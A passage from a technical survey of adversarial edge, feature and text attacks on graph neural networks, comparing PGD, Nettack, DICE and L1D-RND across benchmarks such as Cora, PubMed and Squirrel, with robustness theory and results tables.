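PGD came last partly because its changes transferred badly. On Citeseer with five changes, it misled PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, on 36.9% of the targets, while Nettack misled it on 63.6%. Poor transfer can't be the whole explanation, because PGD also did worse than Nettack against a GCN, the same architecture as PGD's surrogate. On PubMed with five changes, PGD misled the GCN on 46.3% of the targets and Nettack on 58.9%.

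The feature and edge columns are oddly close. If a word matters much less than an edge, changing one feature should do much less damage than changing one edge. Ngo and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that feature attacks follow the same trends, so they focus on edges. They do not say whether the feature versions could also flip edges under the shared budget. If they could, the attacks would probably have used most of the budget on edges, and the similar results would be weak evidence about features.

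The attacks misled the model on 94.85% of low-degree nodes but only 11.92% of high-degree nodes, which fits the dilution in the example. The comparison had no simple baseline for feature attacks because DICE and L1D-RND, the benchmark's random baseline, change only edges.

### Random noise and expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues did test a random feature attack. They added Gaussian noise to every feature, multiplied by a scale ψ, and compared it with white-box PGD at a perturbation rate of 15%. A plain GCN's accuracy was:

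| Graph | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Noise, ψ = 1 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.4% | 41.7% | 54.1% |
| Citeseer | 57.8% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| PubMed | 68.3% | 60.1% | 66.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The stronger noise did more damage than PGD on all four graphs, but it also had a much larger budget, so this doesn't show that noise is the better attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of Cora's roughly 1,430 features has a Euclidean length of about 38 per node, while the feature vector of a paper with 20 words has a length of only 4.5. At equal length, PGD should do far more damage, since a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient and typically has only about 1/38 of the first-order effect of a step along the gradient.

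The same paper proposes a measure of robustness based on random changes. A model's expected vulnerability is the probability that its output moves by more than σ when the input changes at random within a distance ε:

$$\text{Adv}_\varepsilon[f] = P\big(\|f(\tilde A, \tilde X) - f(A, X)\| > \sigma\big).$$

Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate it for features by sampling changes uniformly from the ball. With 1,430 features, half of the samples have a norm above 0.9995ε, so the estimate mostly uses noise of nearly the maximum size. It measures a model's response to random changes, and a low estimate doesn't rule out the rare harmful directions that PGD finds.

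They also prove an upper bound for a GCN with L layers:

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\; \hat w_G \prod_{i=1}^{L} \|W^{(i)}\|_\infty .$$

The weight norms limit how much each layer can amplify a change. The factor $\hat w_G$ is the largest total weight of the walks of length L − 1 that start at any one node, which measures how much the graph can carry to that node. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks have more effect on dense graphs. This seems to contradict the benchmark's result for high-degree nodes, but the attack budgets differ. The bound covers attacks that change every node's features at once. In the example, if every node loses ε of its evidence, u loses 1.12ε with two neighbours and 4.07ε with 99. Having more neighbours protects a node when the attacker can change only a few words.

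GCORN, a defence based on this bound, keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal to limit their norms. Under the PGD feature attack on Cora, GCORN kept 71.1% accuracy, 17 points more than the plain GCN. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) also gives a bound for attacks that change edges and features together.

Some attacks that add nodes also use simple rules. Zheng and colleagues include random injection and PGD among their baselines. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives new nodes random or average features and never updates them. It reports that choosing the starting features more carefully made attacks more successful, with smaller changes to the graph.

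### When the attacker edits text

In a text-attributed graph, every node has raw text, which an encoder turns into a row of X. The encoder can be a word count or a language model such as RoBERTa. An attacker who edits the text cannot choose the row freely, because most vectors near the original correspond to no text. PGD on the vectors can therefore overstate the threat. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) compares text edits and vector changes more fairly by attacking the same nodes with both and holding both to the same cosine similarity with the original.

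Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, found that word-level attacks depend strongly on the encoder. They ran TextFooler, which swaps individual words while trying to preserve the meaning, against a GCN with a MiniLM encoder, then tested the edited texts on models with different encoders.

| Encoder of the tested model | GCN, Cora | GNNGuard, Cora | GCN, PubMed |
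|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, as in the attack | 57.3% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Word counts | 85.3% | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 71.4% | 86.4% |

Changing the encoder removed most of the damage to the GCN, so a test with a mismatched encoder would make the model look robust.

For their main experiments, Lei and colleagues replaced TextFooler with a rule that needs no gradient. They gave GPT-4o-mini a node's text, its class and the classes of its neighbours, and asked for a new text of similar length that fits none of those classes. Like DICE, the rule uses labels to make a node differ from its neighbours, but it changes the node's text instead of its links. The budget limits the number of rewritten nodes, so replacing a whole abstract counts the same as changing one word. The attack rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes and chose nodes with few neighbours more often.

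Plain GCNs held up well against these texts, while GNNGuard and RUNG, two defences that give less weight to dissimilar neighbours, lost much of their accuracy despite having done well against edge attacks. This is probably because a rewritten node no longer resembles its real neighbours, so the defences filter out the links that could have corrected the prediction. Language models that read the node texts directly showed a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness to text and robustness to structure. Because of it, testing with edge attacks alone can favour models that fail when the text changes.

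Newer attacks change both text and edges. In *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), the attacker adds nodes with their own text and edges. In *S-GAP* (2026), one form of attack edits a target's text and edges together. The attacker sees only the clean graph and the training labels, not the victim model or its outputs, and so cannot use the victim's gradient.

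## How DICE chooses edges and why its changes can hurt

DICE is a common low-compute baseline for gradient attacks. It flips edges at random, subject to one condition on the classes of the two nodes, without using a gradient or a trained model. Its inventors designed the rule for another purpose, before attacks on GNNs existed.

### A rule for hiding groups

Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, asked how a group of people could escape software that searches social networks for groups. A journal version followed in 2018. The question matters to activists who want privacy, and also to agencies that want to know how terrorists might avoid detection. Such software looks for sets of people with many links among themselves and few links to everyone else. DICE, short for "Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally", weakens both signs.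 With a budget of b changes, the group

1. deletes d links between its own members, where d is at most b, and
2. adds b − d links between members and outsiders.

In their experiments, Waniek and colleagues randomly chose which links to change. They wanted a rule that people could follow without knowing the network's full structure or having much computing power. On Facebook, following the rule means unfriending some group members and sending friend requests to outsiders.

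The rule targets modularity, a score that many detection algorithms try to maximise. Each group contributes

$$\frac{m_{in}}{m} - \Big(\frac{k}{2m}\Big)^2$$

to the score, where m is the number of edges in the network, $m_{in}$ the number inside the group, and k the number of edge ends that belong to its members. The subtracted term is the share of internal edges that random wiring would produce. In a network of 100 edges, a group with 10 internal and 4 external links has 24 edge ends and contributes about 0.086. Two deletions and two additions leave it with 8 internal and 6 external links, and its contribution falls to 0.068.

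Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on three terrorist networks, parts of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and randomly generated networks. In each test, they tried to hide a group that the algorithm had just found exactly. DICE worked to varying degrees, and least well against Infomap. The number of deletions made little difference. They considered this useful in practice because a group can choose whichever it finds easier, giving up real friendships or adding new ones that need an outsider's consent.

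Each run averaged about one change per group member, roughly eleven times as many per node as a budget of 5% of Cora's edges allows.

### Classes in place of groups

In node classification, the classes take the place of the groups. A global DICE attack with budget Δ uses a share p of the budget to delete random edges between nodes of the same class, and the rest to add edges between random unlinked nodes of different classes. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses DICE for its original purpose, presents the algorithm with this parameter p. If the target group has fewer internal edges than the planned number of deletions, the algorithm deletes all of them.

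With p = ½, 253 flips on Cora delete 126 edges and add 127. An implementation can instead choose between deleting and adding at random before each flip, which makes the split even only on average. With p = 0, the attack only adds edges. The random baseline in the Nettack experiments is this version of DICE applied to a single node.

*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020) uses the global version of DICE and classifies it as a grey-box attack, since the attacker knows the labels but not the model. The paper gives DICE budgets of 10% to 100% of the edges and the gradient attacks budgets of 1% to 10%, so the two ranges overlap only at 10%.

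*Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (Regol, Pal and Coates, 2020) uses a per-node version of DICE. For a target with $d_v$ neighbours, it removes $\lceil \beta d_v \rceil$ of the target's edges at random, regardless of the neighbours' classes, and adds the same number of edges to nodes of other classes. The target keeps its degree, which makes the attack harder to notice. Some deletions can remove a neighbour that was already misleading the model, though this is rare in a strongly homophilous graph.

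In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) varied where DICE flips edges. Their DICE-Free flips edges anywhere in the graph, while DICE-Control makes 10% of its flips between training nodes and 90% between a training node and a node outside the training set.

Both studies gave the attacker the true labels of all nodes. That is a generous assumption for Cora, where the usual training set has labels for only 140 of the 2,708 papers. An attacker with only those labels could train a model and use its predictions for the other nodes, as Xu and colleagues did for PGD. DICE would then need a trained model, but it would still not need gradients to choose edges.

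*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE in a way that matches none of these versions. It says that DICE adds and removes edges while keeping the graph connected, then adjusts the result using the gradient of the model's loss. The original rule has no gradient step, and this description would lead a reader to mistake a heuristic for a gradient attack. The paper's attack code comes from DeepRobust, a software library whose DICE is the random rule, so its results probably come from ordinary DICE.

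### Random flips and the value of labels

Plain random flipping uses no labels. Shanthamallu and colleagues' random attack only adds edges, while Ennadir and colleagues' attack also deletes them. Flipping pairs drawn at random from all node pairs gives nearly the same result as only adding edges. On Cora, only one node pair in 723 is an existing edge, so 253 random flips include at least one deletion about a third of the time.

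Knowing the labels gives DICE less of an advantage over random additions than one might expect. In a graph with seven classes of equal size, six in seven random additions (about 86%) connect nodes of different classes, so DICE could also have added them. The share is 67% with three classes and 50% with two, and unequal classes lower all three figures. On Polblogs, which has two classes, about half of all random additions join blogs of the same class and probably help the model. Random flipping should therefore come closest to DICE on graphs with many classes.

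Labels matter even less for deletions in a homophilous graph, because most existing edges already join nodes of the same class.

### An averaging example

DICE can do damage without any knowledge of the model because most GNNs average over neighbours. Suppose a node's feature is +1 if it belongs to the target's class and −1 if it belongs to the other class. A one-layer model averages the target's own feature with those of its neighbours and predicts the target's class if the result is positive. With S nodes of the target's class in the average, including the target itself, and O nodes of the other class, the average is

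$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

Deleting an edge within the class lowers S by one, and adding an edge to the other class raises O by one. Either change lowers S − O by one, so turning the average negative takes S − O + 1 flips of either kind. Deletions are limited, however, because the attacker cannot remove the target's own feature.

| Neighbours of the target | Average before | After 3 deletions | After 3 additions | Flips needed |
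|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 same class, 2 other | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 3 of either kind |
| 3 same class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 5 additions |
| 30 same class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 32 additions |

Deletions push the first node further below zero than additions do, because they also remove terms from the denominator. But they never change the sign for a node without neighbours of the other class. Such nodes are common in homophilous graphs, and a version of DICE that uses half its budget on deletions wastes that half on them, at least in this example. With noisy features, deletions can still hurt, because a node that loses its neighbours must rely on its own features, which may be misleading.

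For the first node, Regol and colleagues' per-node version with β = 0.5 removes three of the five edges and adds three links to the other class. The average becomes negative in 70% of cases and zero in the other 30%, when the removed edges happen to include both of the node's original links to the other class. The strict rule would bring the average to −0.67 every time with the same six flips.

With more than two classes, DICE also wastes additions by spreading them over all the wrong classes. If each neighbour counts as one vote for its own class, a node with three same-class neighbours has four votes for its class, including its own. An attacker can outvote them by linking the node to five nodes of a single wrong class. If the classes are equally large, DICE needs 7.5 additions on average to give one wrong class five votes when there are three classes, and about 15 when there are seven.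 Gradient attacks avoid this waste because they use their loss to identify which wrong class is closest to winning.

### What the homophily theorem proves

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that under certain conditions, only the flips that DICE permits can hurt. Their setting is an idealised version of the example above:

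- Each node's features point to its class, mixed with a uniform background that makes the signal weaker.
- A share h of every node's neighbours belongs to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The model has two layers, no nonlinearity, and plain averaging over each node and its neighbours. All nodes near the training nodes have the same number of neighbours.
- The attacker makes one flip after training, between the target and another node that the model classifies correctly.

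The attack loss is the negative of the target's margin. If h is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the loss rises only when the attacker deletes an edge within a class or adds one between classes. These changes raise the loss more at the target itself than further away.

Many DICE flips do no harm, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. The theorem also narrows the search only a little. With seven equal classes, DICE can still choose from about six-sevenths of all missing edges when adding, over 3 million on Cora. Choosing well among them is the difficult part, and DICE chooses at random.

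The assumption of plain averaging also matters. A GCN normalises by the degrees of both nodes, so a new link can weaken the target's own features by more than the new neighbour contributes. In the earlier example of a target without neighbours, adding a link that DICE would never add, to a node with eight other neighbours and strong evidence for the target's own class, lowered the margin from 1 to 0.95.

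The choice between true and predicted labels matters when the model makes mistakes, because a misclassified node's true class no longer describes the message it passes on. On real datasets, Zhu and colleagues found that the theorems explained the behaviour of attacks regardless of such mistakes if heterophily was defined by the model's predicted classes. DICE with predicted labels may therefore be no weaker than DICE with true labels, although predicted labels are less accurate.

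A related theorem concerns the weight on a node's own features. A layer can combine them with the average over the neighbours using a fixed weight α, instead of counting the node as one more neighbour. If α is larger than the weight that the plain average would give, a harmful flip raises the attack loss by less. In the example, with α = 0.5 and three same-class neighbours, the result after a additions is

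$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{3-a}{3+a},$$

which stays positive however many edges the attacker adds. Real features are noisy, so the protection is weaker in practice, but the example shows why some architectures that treat a node's own features separately resist edge attacks better than a GCN.

### When neighbours usually differ

Below h = 1/K, which edge flips do harm depends on the degrees of the two nodes. Each node averages its own features with its neighbours' and passes on the result. Suppose there are five classes, no links within a class, and features that identify the class perfectly. On average, a node with two neighbours then passes on a mixture with 33% of its own class and 17% of each other class. With 20 neighbours, the mixture has 5% of its own class and 24% of each other class. Linking a target to a node of its own class with 20 neighbours therefore adds evidence mostly for the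 other classes.

The target's degree matters because the new neighbour's own features also reach it directly in the first layer and stay in the sum through its self-link. For a target with few neighbours, this direct evidence for its true class outweighs the misleading mixture. Zhu and colleagues derive the exact conditions. With d neighbours at the target and $d_a$ at the other node, the harmful flips are the opposite of DICE's if

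$$d > K-2, \qquad d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(K-1)}{d-K+2}, \qquad h < \frac{d_a(d-K+2)-(d+2)(K-1)}{(d+1)\,K\,d_a}.$$

If the target has at most K − 2 neighbours, or the other node has too few, DICE's direction is the harmful one at any level of homophily. For five classes, as in Chameleon and Squirrel, the conditions give these limits:

| Neighbours of the target | Neighbours the other node needs | Highest h, if the other node has 20 neighbours |
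|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | the reversal never happens | none |
| 5 | 14 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.15 |

The last column can never exceed 1/K, which is 0.20 here. Squirrel's edge homophily is 0.22, so on average it falls under the first theorem, in which DICE's direction is correct. The label "heterophilous" is therefore not enough reason to expect DICE to fail on it.

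But neither theorem is enough to predict whether an added cross-class edge does harm in a real graph, because both assume that neighbours from other classes are spread evenly. In the earlier example of four classes that link only in pairs, an added edge between classes 1 and 2 fits the pattern the model has learned, while an edge within class 1 breaks it. The harm from a cross-class edge therefore depends on which two classes it joins.

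A simple experiment could test the theory by comparing DICE with the mirrored rule, which deletes edges between classes and adds edges within them, with both using the same budget and the same split between additions and deletions. The theorems predict that the mirrored rule does more damage only where h is well below 1/K and both nodes have enough neighbours. Ngo and colleagues attacked models on Chameleon and Squirrel, but their seven attacks include neither DICE nor the mirrored rule. The mirrored rule might do less damage than DICE on those graphs, which would not contradict the theorems, given Squirrel's average homophily. A graph with h close to zero and well-connected nodes would make a better test.

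### Where DICE spends its budget

DICE does not use the margin, so it does not distinguish nodes that one flip would misclassify from nodes that need thirty. This matters most for global attacks. If the 506 ends of the 253 flips on Cora land uniformly at random on the 2,708 nodes, about 83% of nodes receive no changed edge, 15.5% receive one, and only 1.5%, about 42 nodes, receive two or more. Nodes that need several flips therefore almost never get them, and many that need only one get none.

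Many of these flips cannot lower the test accuracy directly because they land on nodes that the model already misclassifies or that are outside the test set. Flips outside the test set matter only if they affect a test node within two steps. Added edges do help DICE, since each one gives the nodes at both ends a neighbour from a different class.

DICE's deletions are also biased towards nodes with many neighbours, because a randomly chosen edge is more likely to end at such a node. A node with 30 edges is ten times as likely to lose one as a node with three, and each loss affects it less. The deletions therefore tend to fall where they do the least damage.

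Zhan and Pei showed that the location of the flips can matter a lot, although they tested poisoning rather than test-time attacks. On Cora, DICE-Control did little more damage than DICE-Free at low budgets, but its misclassification rate was 56% higher at a budget of 50% of the edges. Both versions used the same labels and the same rule for additions and deletions, so the difference came from where the flips landed.

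Metattack, the gradient-based poisoning attack, concentrates its flips near the training set without being explicitly directed to. With a global budget of 20%, it made more changes inside the training set than there were edges inside it. Zhan and Pei defended against this by training the GCN on the validation nodes instead, which raised accuracy from 55.9% to 80.5%. Concentrating changes therefore helps only if the attacker knows which nodes matter. An evasion attack with access to the model can identify those nodes from their margins. DICE lacks this information, but it loses less effectiveness if the target nodes change.

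In a targeted attack, DICE does not have to choose which nodes to attack, so most of this disadvantage disappears. It still wastes added edges by spreading them across several wrong classes, and it ignores how much weight each new neighbour will carry.

### L1D-RND

L1D-RND is a targeted rule that Ngo and colleagues introduced in 2026 as a sanity check for more complex attacks. It uses neither labels nor a model. For a target node it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

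1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, add an edge. Otherwise, remove one.
2. To add an edge, collect all nodes that are not neighbours of the target, draw a random share r of them, and link the target to the node with the most neighbours in that sample.
3. To remove an edge, collect the target's neighbours except those that the attack has added, draw a random sample, and cut the link to the neighbour with the highest influence score.

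A node's influence score is the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) of its features and those of all its neighbours. On Cora, this is the total number of words in a paper and in every paper linked to it, so neighbours with many links tend to score highest.

Sampling keeps the rule from linking every target to the graph's largest hub, but only if r is small. With r = 0.1 on Cora, a sample contains at least one of the 27 best-connected papers about 94% of the time, so nearly every added edge leads to a hub.

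The rule takes very little computation because it doesn't train a model. For 50 PubMed targets with one flip each, Ngo and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for L1D-RND and 4,115 seconds for PGD with a surrogate. The rule doesn't check classes, so some of its additions link the target to nodes of the same class, and some of its deletions remove misleading neighbours.

### Do hubs explain its success?

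Ngo and colleagues attribute the success of L1D-RND, especially against defended models, partly to its preference for hubs. They argue that a node with many neighbours collects the most messages and so distorts the target more. This seems inconsistent with how a GCN weights links, because a link to a hub with 99 neighbours had a weight of only about 0.05 in the earlier example.

However, in a two-layer model, the effect of an added edge depends on more than the weight of that link. Suppose a target has two neighbours of its own class, which have no other links. Every node has evidence +1 for the target's class or −1 against it, and the models have no nonlinearity. The table gives the target's final score after one added edge, for a GCN and for models that take plain averages or plain sums over each node and its neighbours. The hub's 99 original neighbours have no other links.

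| Added neighbour | GCN | Plain average | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Wrong class, no other links | 0.70 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Wrong-class hub, neighbours also of the wrong class | 0.49 | 0.38 | −93 |
| Wrong-class hub, neighbours' evidence cancels out | 0.83 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Same-class hub, neighbours also of the same class | 1.20 | 1.00 | 109 |

In the GCN, the hub of wrong-class nodes does more damage than the isolated node, despite its low weight of 0.05. The hub's value after the first layer is about −6.9 because it sums over 99 neighbours, so its weighted contribution is still −0.34.

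But the hub's many neighbours give it only a modest advantage. A wrong-class node lowers the GCN's score by 0.42 if it has no other links, 0.54 with three wrong-class neighbours, 0.60 with nine, and 0.64 with 99. If each of the hub's neighbours had eight other links, the hub would lower the score by only 0.45, hardly more than the node with no other links. The classes around the hub matter more than its size, and L1D-RND doesn't use them. A hub of the target's own class would raise the score.

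Hubs matter far more in models such as GIN, which sum over neighbors without dividing by degree. In these models, one link to a wrong-class hub overwhelms everything else, and one link to a same-class hub makes the target nearly impossible to misclassify. Ngo and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for some architectures but weak for a standard GCN. They also tuned their victim GCNs over sum, mean and max aggregation, so a hub's effect may differ between victims.

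Other evidence suggests that linking to hubs is not generally more effective. In the experiments of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, both PR-BCD and EvA linked mostly to nodes with few neighbours, although they could have chosen hubs. On undefended models and homophilous graphs, L1D-RND ranked last on average among the seven attacks in the benchmark, as one would expect if linking to hubs had little effect there.

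Ngo and colleagues support their explanation with an ablation, in which one version of the rule only adds edges to hubs and another only removes edges. Both did consistently better than fully random flips, and the add-only version often did better than the complete rule. This does not isolate the effect of hubs, because the add-only version also differs from random flipping in never deleting edges, and the averaging example suggests that deletions are often wasted. Comparing it with a version that only adds edges to random nodes, regardless of degree, would separate the two effects.

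## Results on undefended models across datasets

### A direct attack on a GCN

The first experiment to compare PGD and DICE found a wide gap between them. Xu and colleagues let each attack flip 5% of the edges in Cora or Citeseer. Both attacks targeted a GCN trained on 140 labelled papers for Cora and 120 for Citeseer. The GCN's parameters stayed fixed, and PGD used its gradient. The table gives the share of 1,000 test papers that the GCN misclassified, averaged over five random splits.

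| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy flipping | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE was much weaker than PGD. On Cora, DICE caused 7 additional errors among the 1,000 test papers and PGD caused 98. Each used about 250 flips, so DICE needed about 36 flips per additional error and PGD between two and three. The gap was a little smaller on Citeseer, where DICE caused 9 additional errors and PGD caused 71 to 82. DICE spreads its flips over the graph without regard to margins, which severely limits it in a global attack.

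Metattack did much worse than PGD, and on Citeseer it was only 1.4 points ahead of DICE. It chooses flips that damage a model trained on the altered graph, but this GCN had already finished training. When Xu and colleagues let the model retrain, Metattack's misclassification rate rose to 29.6% on Cora and 39.7% on Citeseer, about level with their own min-max attack. They cautioned that the retrained weights might be suboptimal and did not run DICE in that setting. A gradient attack designed for a model that retrains can therefore do little better than a heuristic against a fixed model, even on a graph where PGD does much better.

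PGD gained less from each increase in budget. On Cora, the misclassification rate under PGD with cross-entropy was 32.7% at 10% of the edges, 36.7% at 15% and 40.2% at 20%. The first 5% of the edges added almost 10 points, but the last 5% added only 3.5. Smaller gains would be expected if the first flips go to nodes with small margins, but PGD with cross-entropy also wastes flips on nodes that are already misclassified, so a better loss might have slowed the decline in gains.

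The experiment tested one architecture on two sparse citation graphs, and PGD had complete knowledge of the victim model. Later comparisons changed each of these conditions, and the gap between gradient-based and heuristic attacks changed too.

### Poisoning on Citeseer and Polblogs

*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* compares DICE and random flips with several gradient attacks on four graphs. The experiment tests poisoning, so its results do not carry over directly to test-time attacks, but they show how much the ranking of the attacks can depend on the graph.

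The table gives the victim's accuracy after changes to 5% of the edges, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The attackers see the graph and the labels of 10% of the nodes, and most of the gradient attacks use a GCN without nonlinearities as their surrogate. Of the two versions of Metattack, Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, while Meta-Self uses the surrogate's predicted labels for the unlabelled ones. EpoAtk is a gradient attack with an added exploration step. GraD, the paper's own attack, gives every node equal weight in the loss. GraphSAGE is a GNN that handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

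| Attack | Cora, GCN | Citeseer, GCN | Polblogs, GCN | Polblogs, GAT | Polblogs, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Random | 81.2% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| DICE | 80.9% | 69.0% | 79.2% | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| EpoAtk | 77.0% | 66.3% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| Meta-Train | 76.4% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 71.2% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 83.4% | 64.1% |
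| GraD | 71.4% | 55.8% | 69.5% | 70.8% | 66.0% |

On Cora and Citeseer, DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than a point, much as in the test-time experiment. On Polblogs, DICE lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than EpoAtk and Meta-Train did. Even random flips lowered accuracy more than Meta-Train there at a budget of 3%, to 85.1% compared with 87.7%. The paper describes random flips and DICE as the worst baselines on the GCN, which is true of the citation graphs but not of Polblogs.

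Several properties of Polblogs probably contribute, although the paper does not test them. One is its density, since a 5% budget allows 836 flips for 1,222 blogs, against about 271 flips for Cora's 2,708 papers. If random flips land on all nodes equally, they change at least one edge for about 75% of the blogs and 18% of the papers. Networks of this kind also usually have a few nodes with hundreds of links and many with only a few. A budget that is small relative to the total number of links can therefore be large for a typical blog, and a rule that ignores margins will still hit many vulnerable nodes.

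Polblogs also has no node features, so a GCN has to learn almost everything from the links. On Cora, a GCN can use a paper's words when its citations are misleading.

DICE gains less from labels than one might expect, given that having only two classes should also make them more valuable. If DICE spends half its budget on additions, it adds 418 links between the two political camps. Random flipping adds about 817 links, of which about 409 cross between the camps, so the two attacks add nearly the same number of harmful links. DICE's advantage of 4.8 points on the GCN would then have to come from the rest of the budget, which DICE spends on deleting links within a camp and random flipping mostly spends on adding such links.

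The same arithmetic may explain why random flips did more damage than DICE on Citeseer. With six classes of equal size, five in six random additions connect nodes of different classes. About 197 of the 237 random flips are therefore additions that DICE could have chosen, whereas DICE itself makes only 118 if it splits its budget evenly between additions and deletions. If deletions do little damage, knowing the labels does not make up for using half the budget on them.

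The ranking of the attacks also depended on the victim model's architecture. On GAT, DICE beat every gradient attack except GraD, but its lead over Meta-Self was only 1.6 points, about as much as Meta-Self's results varied between runs. On GraphSAGE, all four gradient attacks beat DICE by 5 to 12 points. Both architectures were given the same altered graphs, so the change in ranking comes only from how each one learned from them.

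GraD remained 11 points ahead of DICE on GAT. GraD's surrogate has the same architecture as Metattack's, and the two attacks differ mainly in the loss. DICE's wins on Polblogs therefore show only that particular gradient attacks performed poorly on this graph. If Meta-Train and EpoAtk had been the only gradient attacks evaluated, the results would have suggested that gradients were not useful there.

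### The design of the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. It used 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to tune the models and 98,960 to test the attacks. All the attacks are targeted, with budgets of one to five edges per target. The results below are for evasion.

The benchmark compares seven attacks. Six of them (FGA, Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) compute their edits on a surrogate, and each uses the same surrogate for every victim model. The surrogate is a GCN for all of these except SGA, which uses a simplified GCN without nonlinearities. GOttack searches only edges that fit certain structural patterns. The seventh attack is the random baseline L1D-RND. The benchmark omits DICE, so it measures how well a rule works without labels but not how much labels would help.

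The four undefended victims are GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA. For each graph, Ngo and colleagues made five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for tuning and 80% for testing. They trained the tuned victim three times on each split and attacked 50 nodes each time, so each rate summarises 750 attacks. They deliberately included targets with very many and very few neighbours, which affects the rates considerably. They stopped any computation that took longer than 120 hours.

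### One edge against a GCN

The table gives the misclassification rate of the GCN after one edge flip.

| Graph | L1D-RND | PGD | PR-BCD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2% | 29.3% | 32.1% | PR-BCD |
| Citeseer | 15.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | PR-BCD |
| PubMed | 10.9% | 34.1% | 29.6% | GOttack, 35.9% |
| Squirrel | 24.9% | 47.7% | 69.9% | PR-BCD |
| Chameleon | 21.9% | 44.0% | 58.0% | FGA, 62.4% |
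| ogbn-arxiv | 16.0% | out of memory | 23.3% | SGA, 36.7% |

Both gradient methods, PGD and PR-BCD, beat the L1D-RND baseline on every graph where they ran. On Cora, L1D-RND changed the prediction for 99 of the 750 targets, PGD for 220 and PR-BCD for 241. PGD changed about 2.2 times as many predictions as the baseline on Cora, 1.7 times as many on Citeseer and 3.1 times as many on PubMed.

These ratios are much smaller than the 14-fold difference between PGD and DICE on Cora in the 2019 experiment. The two experiments use different heuristic rules, but two other differences probably matter more. Here the attack is targeted, so the rule does not have to choose which nodes to attack. PGD also followed the gradient of a surrogate model, which reduced its advantage even though the surrogate and the attacked model were both GCNs.

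On PubMed, PGD, FGA, Nettack, SGA and GOttack all fall between 33.7% and 35.9%. Because they search in different ways, they may have found nearly all the targets that the victim would misclassify after a change to one edge. Alternatively, they may miss the same targets because their surrogates are similar. Testing every possible single-edge change on the victim would distinguish these explanations. With 19,716 candidate edges per target, this is feasible for a few targets.

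The baseline uses additional edges inefficiently on homophilous graphs. With five edges it misled the GCN on 32.1% of the Cora targets, hardly more than PGD did with one. On PubMed it reached 23.6% with five edges, below PGD's 34.1% with one. Nettack, the best attack overall on the three homophilous graphs, reached 63.7% on Cora and 58.7% on PubMed with five edges. The baseline takes less computation but needs more edges to succeed as often, and attackers are usually limited more by the number of edges they can add than by computing time.

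### Squirrel and Chameleon

The baseline does better on the heterophilous graphs after the first edge, but its results there are very uneven. The table shows the GCN's misclassification rate with the standard deviation across runs.

| Graph | Edges | L1D-RND | PGD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 1 | 24.9 ± 33.1% | 47.7 ± 10.3% | 69.9 ± 10.8% |
| | 2 | 64.5 ± 6.9% | 58.9 ± 12.3% | 69.7 ± 6.4% |
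| | 3 | 72.8 ± 7.4% | 65.9 ± 10.0% | 69.6 ± 6.6% |
| | 5 | 71.5 ± 4.6% | 64.8 ± 13.5% | 73.1 ± 5.1% |
| Chameleon | 1 | 21.9 ± 28.9% | 44.0 ± 21.0% | 58.0 ± 18.5% |
| | 2 | 50.9 ± 9.7% | 50.5 ± 18.1% | 67.9 ± 20.5% |
| | 3 | 62.0 ± 6.1% | 61.1 ± 14.6% | 70.3 ± 8.9% |
| | 5 | 66.5 ± 7.1% | 59.5 ± 14.1% | 73.5 ± 8.8% |

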